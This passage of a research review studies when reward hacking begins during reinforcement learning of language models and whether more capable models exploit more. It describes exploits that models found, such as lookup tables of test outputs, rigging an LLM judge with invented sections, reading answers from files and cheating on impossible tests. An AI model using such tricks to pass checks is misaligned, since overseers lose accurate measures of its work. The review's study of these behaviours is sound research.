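Both methods have an error of exactly zero on one of the eight recipes, which uses a lower learning rate. Deng and colleagues assign the last training step to any run that never reaches the threshold, so most runs of this recipe, real and simulated, probably never reached it. Without this recipe, the errors are 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the real runs. Correctly predicting that a recipe won't produce hacking is still useful, but it doesn't show how accurately a method predicts the step at which hacking begins.

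SimHack doesn't measure how well the policy can carry out the exploit. It doesn't separate attempts from successes, and it gives a small positive chance of hacking even to puzzles where the untrained policy never hacked, so it can't represent an exploit that is impossible at first. It still forecast onset well, and what it learned from the small model carried over to one nearly seven times larger. This transfer would be surprising if onset depended mainly on a skill that the two models acquire at different speeds.

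All eight recipes used the run_tests() loophole, which takes almost no skill, so a skill score could add little to the forecast. Hard-coding would be a better test, but Deng and colleagues report only a graph of simulated and real runs for it, with no numerical error. The simulator already accounts for general competence through the honest solve rate, which it takes as an input and updates throughout the simulated run. It can therefore represent competition between honest work and the exploit. No one has tested whether a skill score would improve the forecast for a difficult exploit, such as reading answers from a running grader.

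### Counting successes instead of steps

A toy experiment tests step count more directly. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on text puzzles where a key usually opens a chest. Occasionally the lock has changed and only a hammer works, so the model does better if it switches to the hammer after a couple of failures with the key. Switching is a correct action, not an exploit, but GRPO reinforces any rare success in the same way. Because the researchers wrote all the training games, they could set how often the model switched before reinforcement learning.

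When the switch was almost too rare to learn, a run usually learned it for all nine rules tested or for none. The best predictor of the outcome was the expected number of groups with at least one success, calculated by adding up every group's chance of containing one. When about 10 such groups were expected, one run in ten learned to switch. Half did at 35, and nine in ten did at 80.

Extra steps alone made no difference. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues spread the same 1,600 problems over four times as many steps, 6 of 10 runs learned to switch, as before. When they showed each of 400 problems eight times instead of once, the number of runs that learned to switch rose from 1 of 10 to all 10. Repetition helped because each showing was a new chance for a group to contain a success.

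If an exploit succeeds in 0.2% of rollouts and each step has 16 groups of 16 rollouts, about one group every two steps would contain a success. A run would then collect 35 successful groups in roughly 70 steps. At a success rate of 0.02%, it would need almost 700 steps. These numbers are only illustrative because the threshold of 35 shifted with the learning rate, the optimiser and the model size, although counting successful groups remained the right measure in every case.

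The count also helps explain why more rollouts per puzzle can have opposite effects. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues kept the total number of attempts fixed, so larger groups meant fewer groups. Only 1 run in 10 learned with groups of 256, compared with 9 in 10 with groups of 4. Deng and colleagues added rollouts while keeping 16 puzzles per step, so each group became more likely to contain a hack.

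This suggests another way to look for a capability gate. The expected count uses the untrained model's success rate, so if practice on honest tasks opens a gate, the exploit should become common even in runs where that count is far too low to explain it. The count would have to include every task where the same trick works, though. In one run, the model learned to use the hammer's equivalent for a rule on which it had never tried it during training, and its probability of doing so rose by 93 percentage points. A researcher who counted successes on that rule alone would have wrongly concluded that no earlier successes could explain the behaviour.

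### Judge biases that took hold early or late

Wang and colleagues held the model fixed and changed the exploit. In CHERRL, their environment with a biased judge model, they rewarded Qwen3-4B for one of four features in each run, on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for answering health questions. The table compares the onsets with how often the untrained model produced each feature when asked:

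| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Success when asked | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Warm closing phrases | 68 | 99% | 1.02 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 100% | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 100% | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Rigid format | 301 | 66% | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 95% | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 95% | 0.53 |
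| Instructions | Warm closing phrases | None seen | 99% | Not given |
| Health | Rigid format | None seen | 66% | Not given |

Onset varied by a factor of seven with the same starting model, so no single step count would have predicted it. The model's skill at an exploit was little better as a predictor. The model could praise itself almost whenever asked, yet self-praise was the last exploit to appear in both datasets. The rigid format was much harder to produce, but it appeared about 180 steps before self-praise on the instruction dataset.

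Wang and colleagues explain the order by how closely each feature was associated with doing the task well. They measured this over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a good response has the feature divided by the odds that a poor one does. If 20% of good responses and 32% of poor ones contain self-praise, for example, the odds are 0.25 and 0.47, and the ratio is 0.53. When training reinforces good responses, it also reinforces the features that often accompany them. If a feature mostly accompanies poor responses, their lower quality scores offset some of its bonus, so training favours it less at first.

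Across the six runs with an onset, odds ratio and onset have a fairly strong rank correlation of −0.83. With so few runs, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Wang and colleagues also changed the size of the bonus in some runs, and features with lower odds ratios still took longer to appear.

Rarity could explain some of the same differences. Wang and colleagues suggest that two of the features never took hold because they were rare, but they don't compare the features' starting rates with their onsets. The 60-step window also ends just before the earliest onset, so training may already have made the warm closing phrases more common when they measured the ratio.

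Skill did seem to affect what happened after onset. In the other runs, the share of responses with the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The rigid format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring responses, and a larger bonus didn't speed it up. Difficulty therefore seems to have slowed the spread of this exploit more than its discovery. Slow discovery and slow spread are hard to tell apart from onset alone, since an exploit that spreads slowly also takes longer to reach any threshold.

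### When a stable skill score misleads

Direct evidence would come from training many runs with different recipes and measuring the relevant skill at each checkpoint. These invented numbers show how such a comparison could go wrong. Four runs reach onset at steps 60, 110, 150 and 240. Their scores at those steps on a probe of the skill, such as the success rate when the prompt describes the exploit, are 0.42, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.44.

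Onset occurs at step 140 on average, with a standard deviation of 76 steps (54% of the mean). The probe score at onset averages 0.43, with a standard deviation of 0.022 (5% of the mean). Skill therefore appears to predict onset better than step count does, with about a tenth of the relative spread.

But the score may have stopped rising long before any of the runs began to hack. Here is what the probe might have shown 40 steps before onset in each case:

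| Onset | Score at onset | 40 steps earlier, if still rising | 40 steps earlier, if levelled off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| 110 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 150 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 240 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.43 |

If the score has levelled off, it will be close to 0.43 at almost any step. Its spread at onset is 5% whether it has levelled off or is still rising, but only a rising score helps predict when hacking will start.

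To compare a skill score with step count as a predictor, divide the error in the score by the score's rise per step, which gives the error in steps. Suppose a researcher predicts that hacking will begin when the score reaches 0.43, with a typical error of 0.022. If the score rises by 0.005 per step, the prediction is off by about 4 steps. If it rises by only 0.0002 per step, the prediction is off by 110 steps, which is worse than always guessing step 140. The researcher should also set the threshold using three of the runs and test it on the fourth, because a threshold tends to look good on the runs used to choose it.

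Relative spread also depends on where a scale's zero is set. If the untrained policy scores 0.40, the runs have gained 0.02, 0.05, 0 and 0.04 by onset, and the relative spread of those gains is 81%.

The comparison should also include runs that never hack. A policy that passes 0.43 without ever hacking is evidence against a skill threshold, but a table of onsets would omit its run. Similarly, the runs that Wong and colleagues extended from 400 to 800 steps with little change in hacking are evidence against a fixed step count. Deng and colleagues record the last step as the onset for runs that never hack, which keeps them in the data but makes the onsets look more alike than they are. Survival analysis would instead treat these runs as not having hacked by their last step.

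### How far the policy has moved

The total change in the policy since training began also competes with skill as a predictor of onset. Researchers usually measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy. For each response that the current policy produces, they take the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the starting policy, then average over responses. The divergence is zero if the policy hasn't changed, and it grows as the policy favours responses that the starting policy would rarely produce.

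The idea that this quantity predicts overoptimisation comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Its experiments used one reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained other models on its labels to serve as proxies. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward under reinforcement learning closely followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

which rises at first, peaks and then falls. The constants α and β depend on the size of the proxy model and the amount of data behind it. For a given proxy, the formula predicts when true reward will start to fall from how far the policy has moved, without using the number of steps.

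In the invented example, the KL divergence at onset could easily be 2.9, 3.1, 2.8 and 3.0. Its relative spread would be 4%, so it would predict onset as well as the skill score does. A lower learning rate usually slows the growth of both skill and KL, so varying it wouldn't show which one predicts onset better. Varying a penalty on KL might help. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that a stronger penalty can mean more steps before the policy reaches a given distance. But the penalty also holds back the exploit directly.

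KL at onset can look stable for a trivial reason too. Suppose exploits go from 0.1% of rollouts to half of them. That change requires a KL divergence of at least

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.999) ≈ 2.8,

whatever else training has done. Every run that starts at 0.1% will therefore have a KL of at least 2.8 when it crosses the one-half threshold, because the hacking itself contributes that much. To use KL as a predictor, a researcher would have to measure it before the exploit spreads.

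There doesn't seem to be one KL value at which policies start to exploit their rewards. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes a training method that rewards varied output instead of penalising distance from the starting policy. In Pythia models of 1 and 6.9 billion parameters, KL grew steadily without an immediate collapse, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model was severely overoptimised at similar values. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports a policy that moved far from its starting point and still performed well, because its reward model was deliberately cautious. A large KL means the policy has changed a lot, which may be what the designers wanted.

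True performance can also fall while KL still looks tiny. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained with GRPO on legal questions became less accurate within the first tenth of training:

| Step (of 476) | KL | Proxy reward | Accuracy on 84 held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.35 | 50% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.34 | 44% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.09 | 33% |

These values may be averages per token, as in many training logs. If so, they aren't comparable with the 2.8 above, which is per response. At 0.0073 per token, a 400-token response would total about 2.9. Because the table comes from a single run, step count, KL and proxy reward rise together, and we can't tell from it which of them predicts the fall in accuracy.

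### Teaching the skill beforehand

Comparing predictors across existing runs can only show what tends to accompany onset. To test whether a missing skill causes the delay, a researcher has to teach the model that skill beforehand, in an environment where the exploit doesn't work, and see whether onset comes earlier.

The exploit should plausibly require a skill. Reading the expected answer from a running grader is a good candidate. One copy of the starting model would practise debugging tasks that involve inspecting the functions that called a program, with a grader whose answers it can't access. A second copy would practise an unrelated skill, such as parsing text, until its KL divergence from the starting model and its honest solve rate roughly matched the first copy's. A third would get no practice. All three would then train under the same recipe in the flawed environment, and the researcher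 would count steps from the start of that phase.

The explanations predict different onsets relative to the copy without practice:

| What determines onset | Copy with the relevant skill | Copy with the unrelated skill |
|---|---|---|
| A capability gate | Earlier | Little change |
| Steps spent in the flawed environment | No change | No change |
| Amplification of an exploit that already works | Little change | Little change |
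| Returns to honest work | Later, if practice improved honest work | Later, for the same reason |
| Missing knowledge or inclination | Little change | Little change |
| Distance from the original policy | Earlier | Earlier by a similar amount |

Practice could also make the first copy more likely to try the exploit, since a model that has spent 100 steps inspecting other functions may keep doing so. The researcher would therefore need to measure each copy's attempt rate without a hint and its success rate with a hint before the main run. The result supports a gate most clearly if practice raises the success rate without changing the attempt rate.

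An earlier onset after practice would show that the skill helps, but not that a lack of it delays hacking in ordinary runs. Showing that would require the copy without practice to learn the skill during the main run, with its success rate under the same hint staying near zero until shortly before its own onset. Varying the amount of practice would be a further check. If a lack of skill delays hacking, 50 steps of practice should bring onset forward by less than 100 steps do, and additional practice once the exploit works reliably should not bring it forward any further.

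Wu and Tang's honestly trained models are the closest existing case, but their exploit needed almost no skill. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues controlled the starting point most tightly, but they varied how often the model made the switch rather than how well it could make it.

Single runs of one recipe seem to vary by something like 45% of the typical onset, judging by the differences between sets of five runs in Deng and colleagues' data. With that much variation, the experiment would need about 13 runs of each copy for an 80% chance of detecting a halved onset, and about 50 of each to detect a reduction of a quarter. Runs with their 4-billion-parameter model took 49 GPU-hours on average, so the 39 runs needed to detect a halved onset would take about 1,900 GPU-hours, roughly a fifth of what they used for their whole collection, plus the time for the practice. A harder exploit would probably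 need a larger model and longer runs, and therefore more compute.

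## Whether more capable models exploit more

Teaching a model the relevant skill beforehand would take thousands of GPU-hours, but comparing existing models takes much less compute. If an exploit requires a skill, models should fail at it below some level of ability and succeed above that level. Exploitation falls with ability in some of the available comparisons, rises in others, and has no clear relation to it in several.

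### A gap that shrinks with ability

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, report that exploitation clearly falls as models become more capable. They asked coding agents to build 30 systems from scratch, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see one set of tests, most of which check a single feature, but not a second set that checks the same features in combination. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test combines both in one query. The specification requires these combinations, so a complete program would pass both sets.

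Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking as the gap between a model's pass rates on visible and hidden tests. Every model scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones, so their gaps were larger.

The gap between visible and hidden test scores can reflect honest but incomplete work as well as exploits. One agent wrote separate code for each database feature, and the pieces could not work together. It passed all the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 points, but Zhao and colleagues don't consider this deliberate hacking. They sorted the programs by type of failure and found that deliberate exploits were rare.

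Since visible scores hardly differ between models, the gap mostly measures how often a model's programs fail the hidden tests. Suppose two models each pass 98% of the visible tests, but one passes 80% of the hidden tests and the other 50%. Their gaps are 18 and 48 points, even if neither cheated. Stronger models would therefore have smaller gaps just by writing better programs.

The most blatant exploit came from a capable agent, OpenAI's Codex, which had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line lookup table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, it had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent favoured versions with high visible scores, so it selected the table.

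In a separate project, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a better honest compiler under human supervision. It passes 97.8% of the same visible tests, so a search that compared it with the lookup table would have gained little by choosing the table.

### Easy exploits before and after reinforcement learning

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, measured exploits more directly. They built eight environments, three for coding and five for other work, and mostly chose exploits that weak models could also carry out. In one environment, a sales agent short of its quota can log an invalid sale. In another, a customer service agent can send its rating link only to friendly customers. The coding environments include problems with one incorrect test, which a model can pass only by writing code that doesn't follow the problem statement.

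Every frontier model tested exploited most of the environments at least some of the time. xAI's Grok 4 had the highest average exploit rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest.

They also compared four open models with later versions trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning. The later version exploited more in all four pairs, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. The pairs were DeepSeek V3 and R1, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2, Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B, and two stages of OLMo 3. OLMo had the smallest increase, perhaps because its earlier version had already learned from the written reasoning of QwQ and R1.

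Much of this increase probably reflects a greater inclination to exploit rather than greater skill. In one multiple-choice environment, the prompt tells the model which wrong answer will earn the most points, so the exploit takes almost no skill. The exploit in the data-entry environment depends more on skill. The model works through several tasks on a command line, but one task has no description, and the model can invent an answer that passes a loose format check. Before reinforcement learning, some models had trouble getting that far, so they couldn't exploit the check.

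Average exploit rates rose by 301% in the coding environments and by 43% in the others. Better tool use may explain part of the difference, but the models had also trained on coding problems, where they may have earned reward for similar exploits. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had no access to the training runs, so they could not tell how much each factor contributed.

Giving a model more time to reason is another way to vary its ability, and it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. All six models in this test exploited more overall at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model also had at least one environment where extra reasoning reduced exploitation. The Claude models, for example, logged fewer invalid sales with more reasoning, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro logged more.

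Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation for those reductions, since more reasoning should rarely make a model worse at an easy exploit. Reasoning can help a model find a loophole, but it can also lead the model not to use it. The two Claude models used exploits at least as often with no reasoning as with either amount of reasoning.

### Similar ability, different rates

Ability is a poor guide to exploitation across models from different companies. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* lists both success and exploit rates for its 13 models, including these five:

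| Model | Tasks solved | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% |

Across the 13 models in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, the rank correlation between how often a model solved tasks and how often it used exploits is only about 0.06. The two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1-Zero, share an architecture and pretraining data but were trained differently afterwards. R1-Zero solved slightly more tasks than V3 and used exploits over 20 times as often. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, the rank correlation between how often 12 models won honestly and how often they cheated is about 0.2, which could easily be chance with so few models.

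These models differ in safety training as well as ability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, does not infer a general effect of scale from such comparisons, because they don't separate scale from training, prompting or the choice of tasks.

A sharp threshold can also appear without any difference in skill. In another experiment from *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, models played Wordle, a word-guessing game, with the answer in a file on the same computer. When the prompt gave the file's location, Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 read the answer in every trial. When they had to list the contents of their own folder to find it, they never did. Both models could surely write the short command needed to list a folder, so they missed the answer because they didn't look for it.

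A model's inclination to exploit also shows in attempts that cannot succeed. *Coding or Cheating?* gave models 20 repair tasks from Linux and two other large software projects, after removing every trace of the real fixes so that skill at retrieving them could not affect the outcome. Nearly all of the eight main models still searched for the fixes in the project's history, its raw storage or the rest of the computer. Claude Opus 4.8, tested separately as a baseline, did not.

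More capable models tend to exploit more when honest work cannot pass the tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the instructions, so any model that followed the instructions would fail. On large software projects, more capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks in which one test had a wrong expected value.

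Even there, the trend had exceptions. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7. Instructions also changed how often a model cheated, even when its skill stayed the same. On a set of shorter problems, Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from over 85% to 1% by telling it to stop and report any faulty test.

### A late exploit in the smallest model

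A case from April 2026 reverses the expected order. In *When the Judge Gets Played*, Su (2026) trained four models with GRPO: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Su trained each model in four runs, each with a different mixture of rewards. In one mixture, the only reward came from GPT-4o, which judged whether the model's answers to general-knowledge questions matched the reference answers.

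Only one of the 16 runs produced an exploit, and it used the smallest model trained on that reward alone. For about 400 steps, GPT-4o marked roughly 5% of this model's answers to a separate set of questions as correct. The figure then rose to about 95% within a few hundred steps. The model had learned to write longer answers with headings, bullet points and invented sections labelled "Key context", which made GPT-4o accept wrong answers.

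The size of the effect is uncertain. In a check on 150 questions at the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the answers, far below the 95% on the training curve, and Su doesn't explain the difference. But only 6.7% of the answers contained the reference answer, so most of the accepted answers were probably wrong.

The exploit, which consisted of formatting answers so that they were more likely to be judged correct, needed very little skill. Su asked GPT-4o to reformat answers from models that hadn't learned the exploit, without changing the content, and the share judged correct rose by 7 to 13 percentage points. GPT-4o may have caused some of this gain by correcting the answers. But the models could already produce the formatting. In some of their runs, up to 22% of answers to the type of question used in training had headings, compared with 59% in the run where the model learned the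 exploit.

A missing skill is therefore a poor explanation for the late, sudden onset, as it was for Prime Intellect's hidden words. The 400-step delay is still puzzling, because if ordinary headings were enough to fool the judge, training should have favoured them much sooner. The model may have had to find a rarer combination by chance, such as headings with an invented context section.

The larger models' failure to learn the trick is weak evidence that size protects against it. Only four runs used the judge's reward alone. If size made no difference and exactly one of those runs learned the trick, it would be the smallest model's run a quarter of the time. The larger models may also have received more reward for honest answers, which would have left less to gain from the trick.

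### Why ability can push either way

Greater capability can raise both an exploit's success rate and the honest pass rate, so whether a more capable model exploits more depends on how much each rate rises.

Suppose a weak, a middling and a strong model train on the same puzzles. The easy exploit is to quit early with a success code. A random check blocks it 40% of the time, so it succeeds 60% of the time for every model. The hard exploit is to read answers from the running grader, which succeeds 2%, 70% and 80% of the time for the three models. This table subtracts the honest pass rate from each exploit's success rate, in percentage points:

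| Puzzles | Model | Honest pass rate | Advantage of easy exploit | Advantage of hard exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Weak | 10% | +50 | −8 |
| Ordinary | Middling | 40% | +20 | +30 |
| Ordinary | Strong | 90% | −30 | −10 |
| Difficult | Weak | 1% | +59 | +1 |
| Difficult | Middling | 10% | +50 | +60 |
| Difficult | Strong | 40% | +20 | +40 |

If ordinary puzzles had only the easy exploit, the weak and mid-level models would learn it and the strong one wouldn't. If they had the hard exploit instead, only the mid-level model would learn it. If difficult puzzles had only the hard exploit, the mid-level and strong models would learn it, but the weak model would gain almost nothing from it.

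No model can pass the tasks in *ImpossibleBench* honestly, so greater ability doesn't help a model pass without cheating. That may be why exploitation generally rose with ability there. In *SpecBench*, honest programs can pass every test, and models that program better have less to gain from a lookup table.

Experiments that train models of different sizes have also produced conflicting results, as the example would suggest. Beigi and colleagues found that their 14-billion-parameter model exploited its grader far more than their 1.5-billion-parameter one. In older experiments by Pan and colleagues, true reward fell as model size increased for five of the nine proxies. But *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports less hacking in larger models, at sizes up to 32 billion parameters. Its lowest hacking rate, 11.9%, came from the largest model, trained with an improved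 reward and clean data.

The example leaves out how inclined a model is to use exploits, which can outweigh both effects. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved nearly the same share of tasks, but only o3 used exploits on the standard versions.

### Size and timing

Most of these results, like the comparisons by Pan and colleagues, come from finished models and don't show when exploitation began. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested each model only before and after reinforcement learning, so they leave open whether exploitation rises suddenly or smoothly during training.

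A real skill threshold between models need not produce a gate during training. Suppose a small model can never carry out an exploit, while a large one could do so before reinforcement learning began. Neither model crosses the threshold during training, so any delay before the large model exploits the grader must have another cause, such as slow amplification.

The few comparisons that follow models of different sizes through training show no simple effect of size on when exploits appear. Prime Intellect's 3B model began using the hidden word no sooner than its 1B model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three Qwen2.5 models trained on medical questions against a weak automatic grader. Larger models earned more reward from a separate reference panel. But of the points the grader newly awarded during training, the share the panel rejected grew at a similar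 rate in all three models.

The panel's reward peaked at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter model, step 200 for the 14-billion-parameter model and step 400 for the 32-billion-parameter model. These peaks only roughly show when exploitation began to outweigh real improvement. Every model finished training with a panel reward less than 2% below its peak, so small fluctuations could have moved the peaks by many steps.
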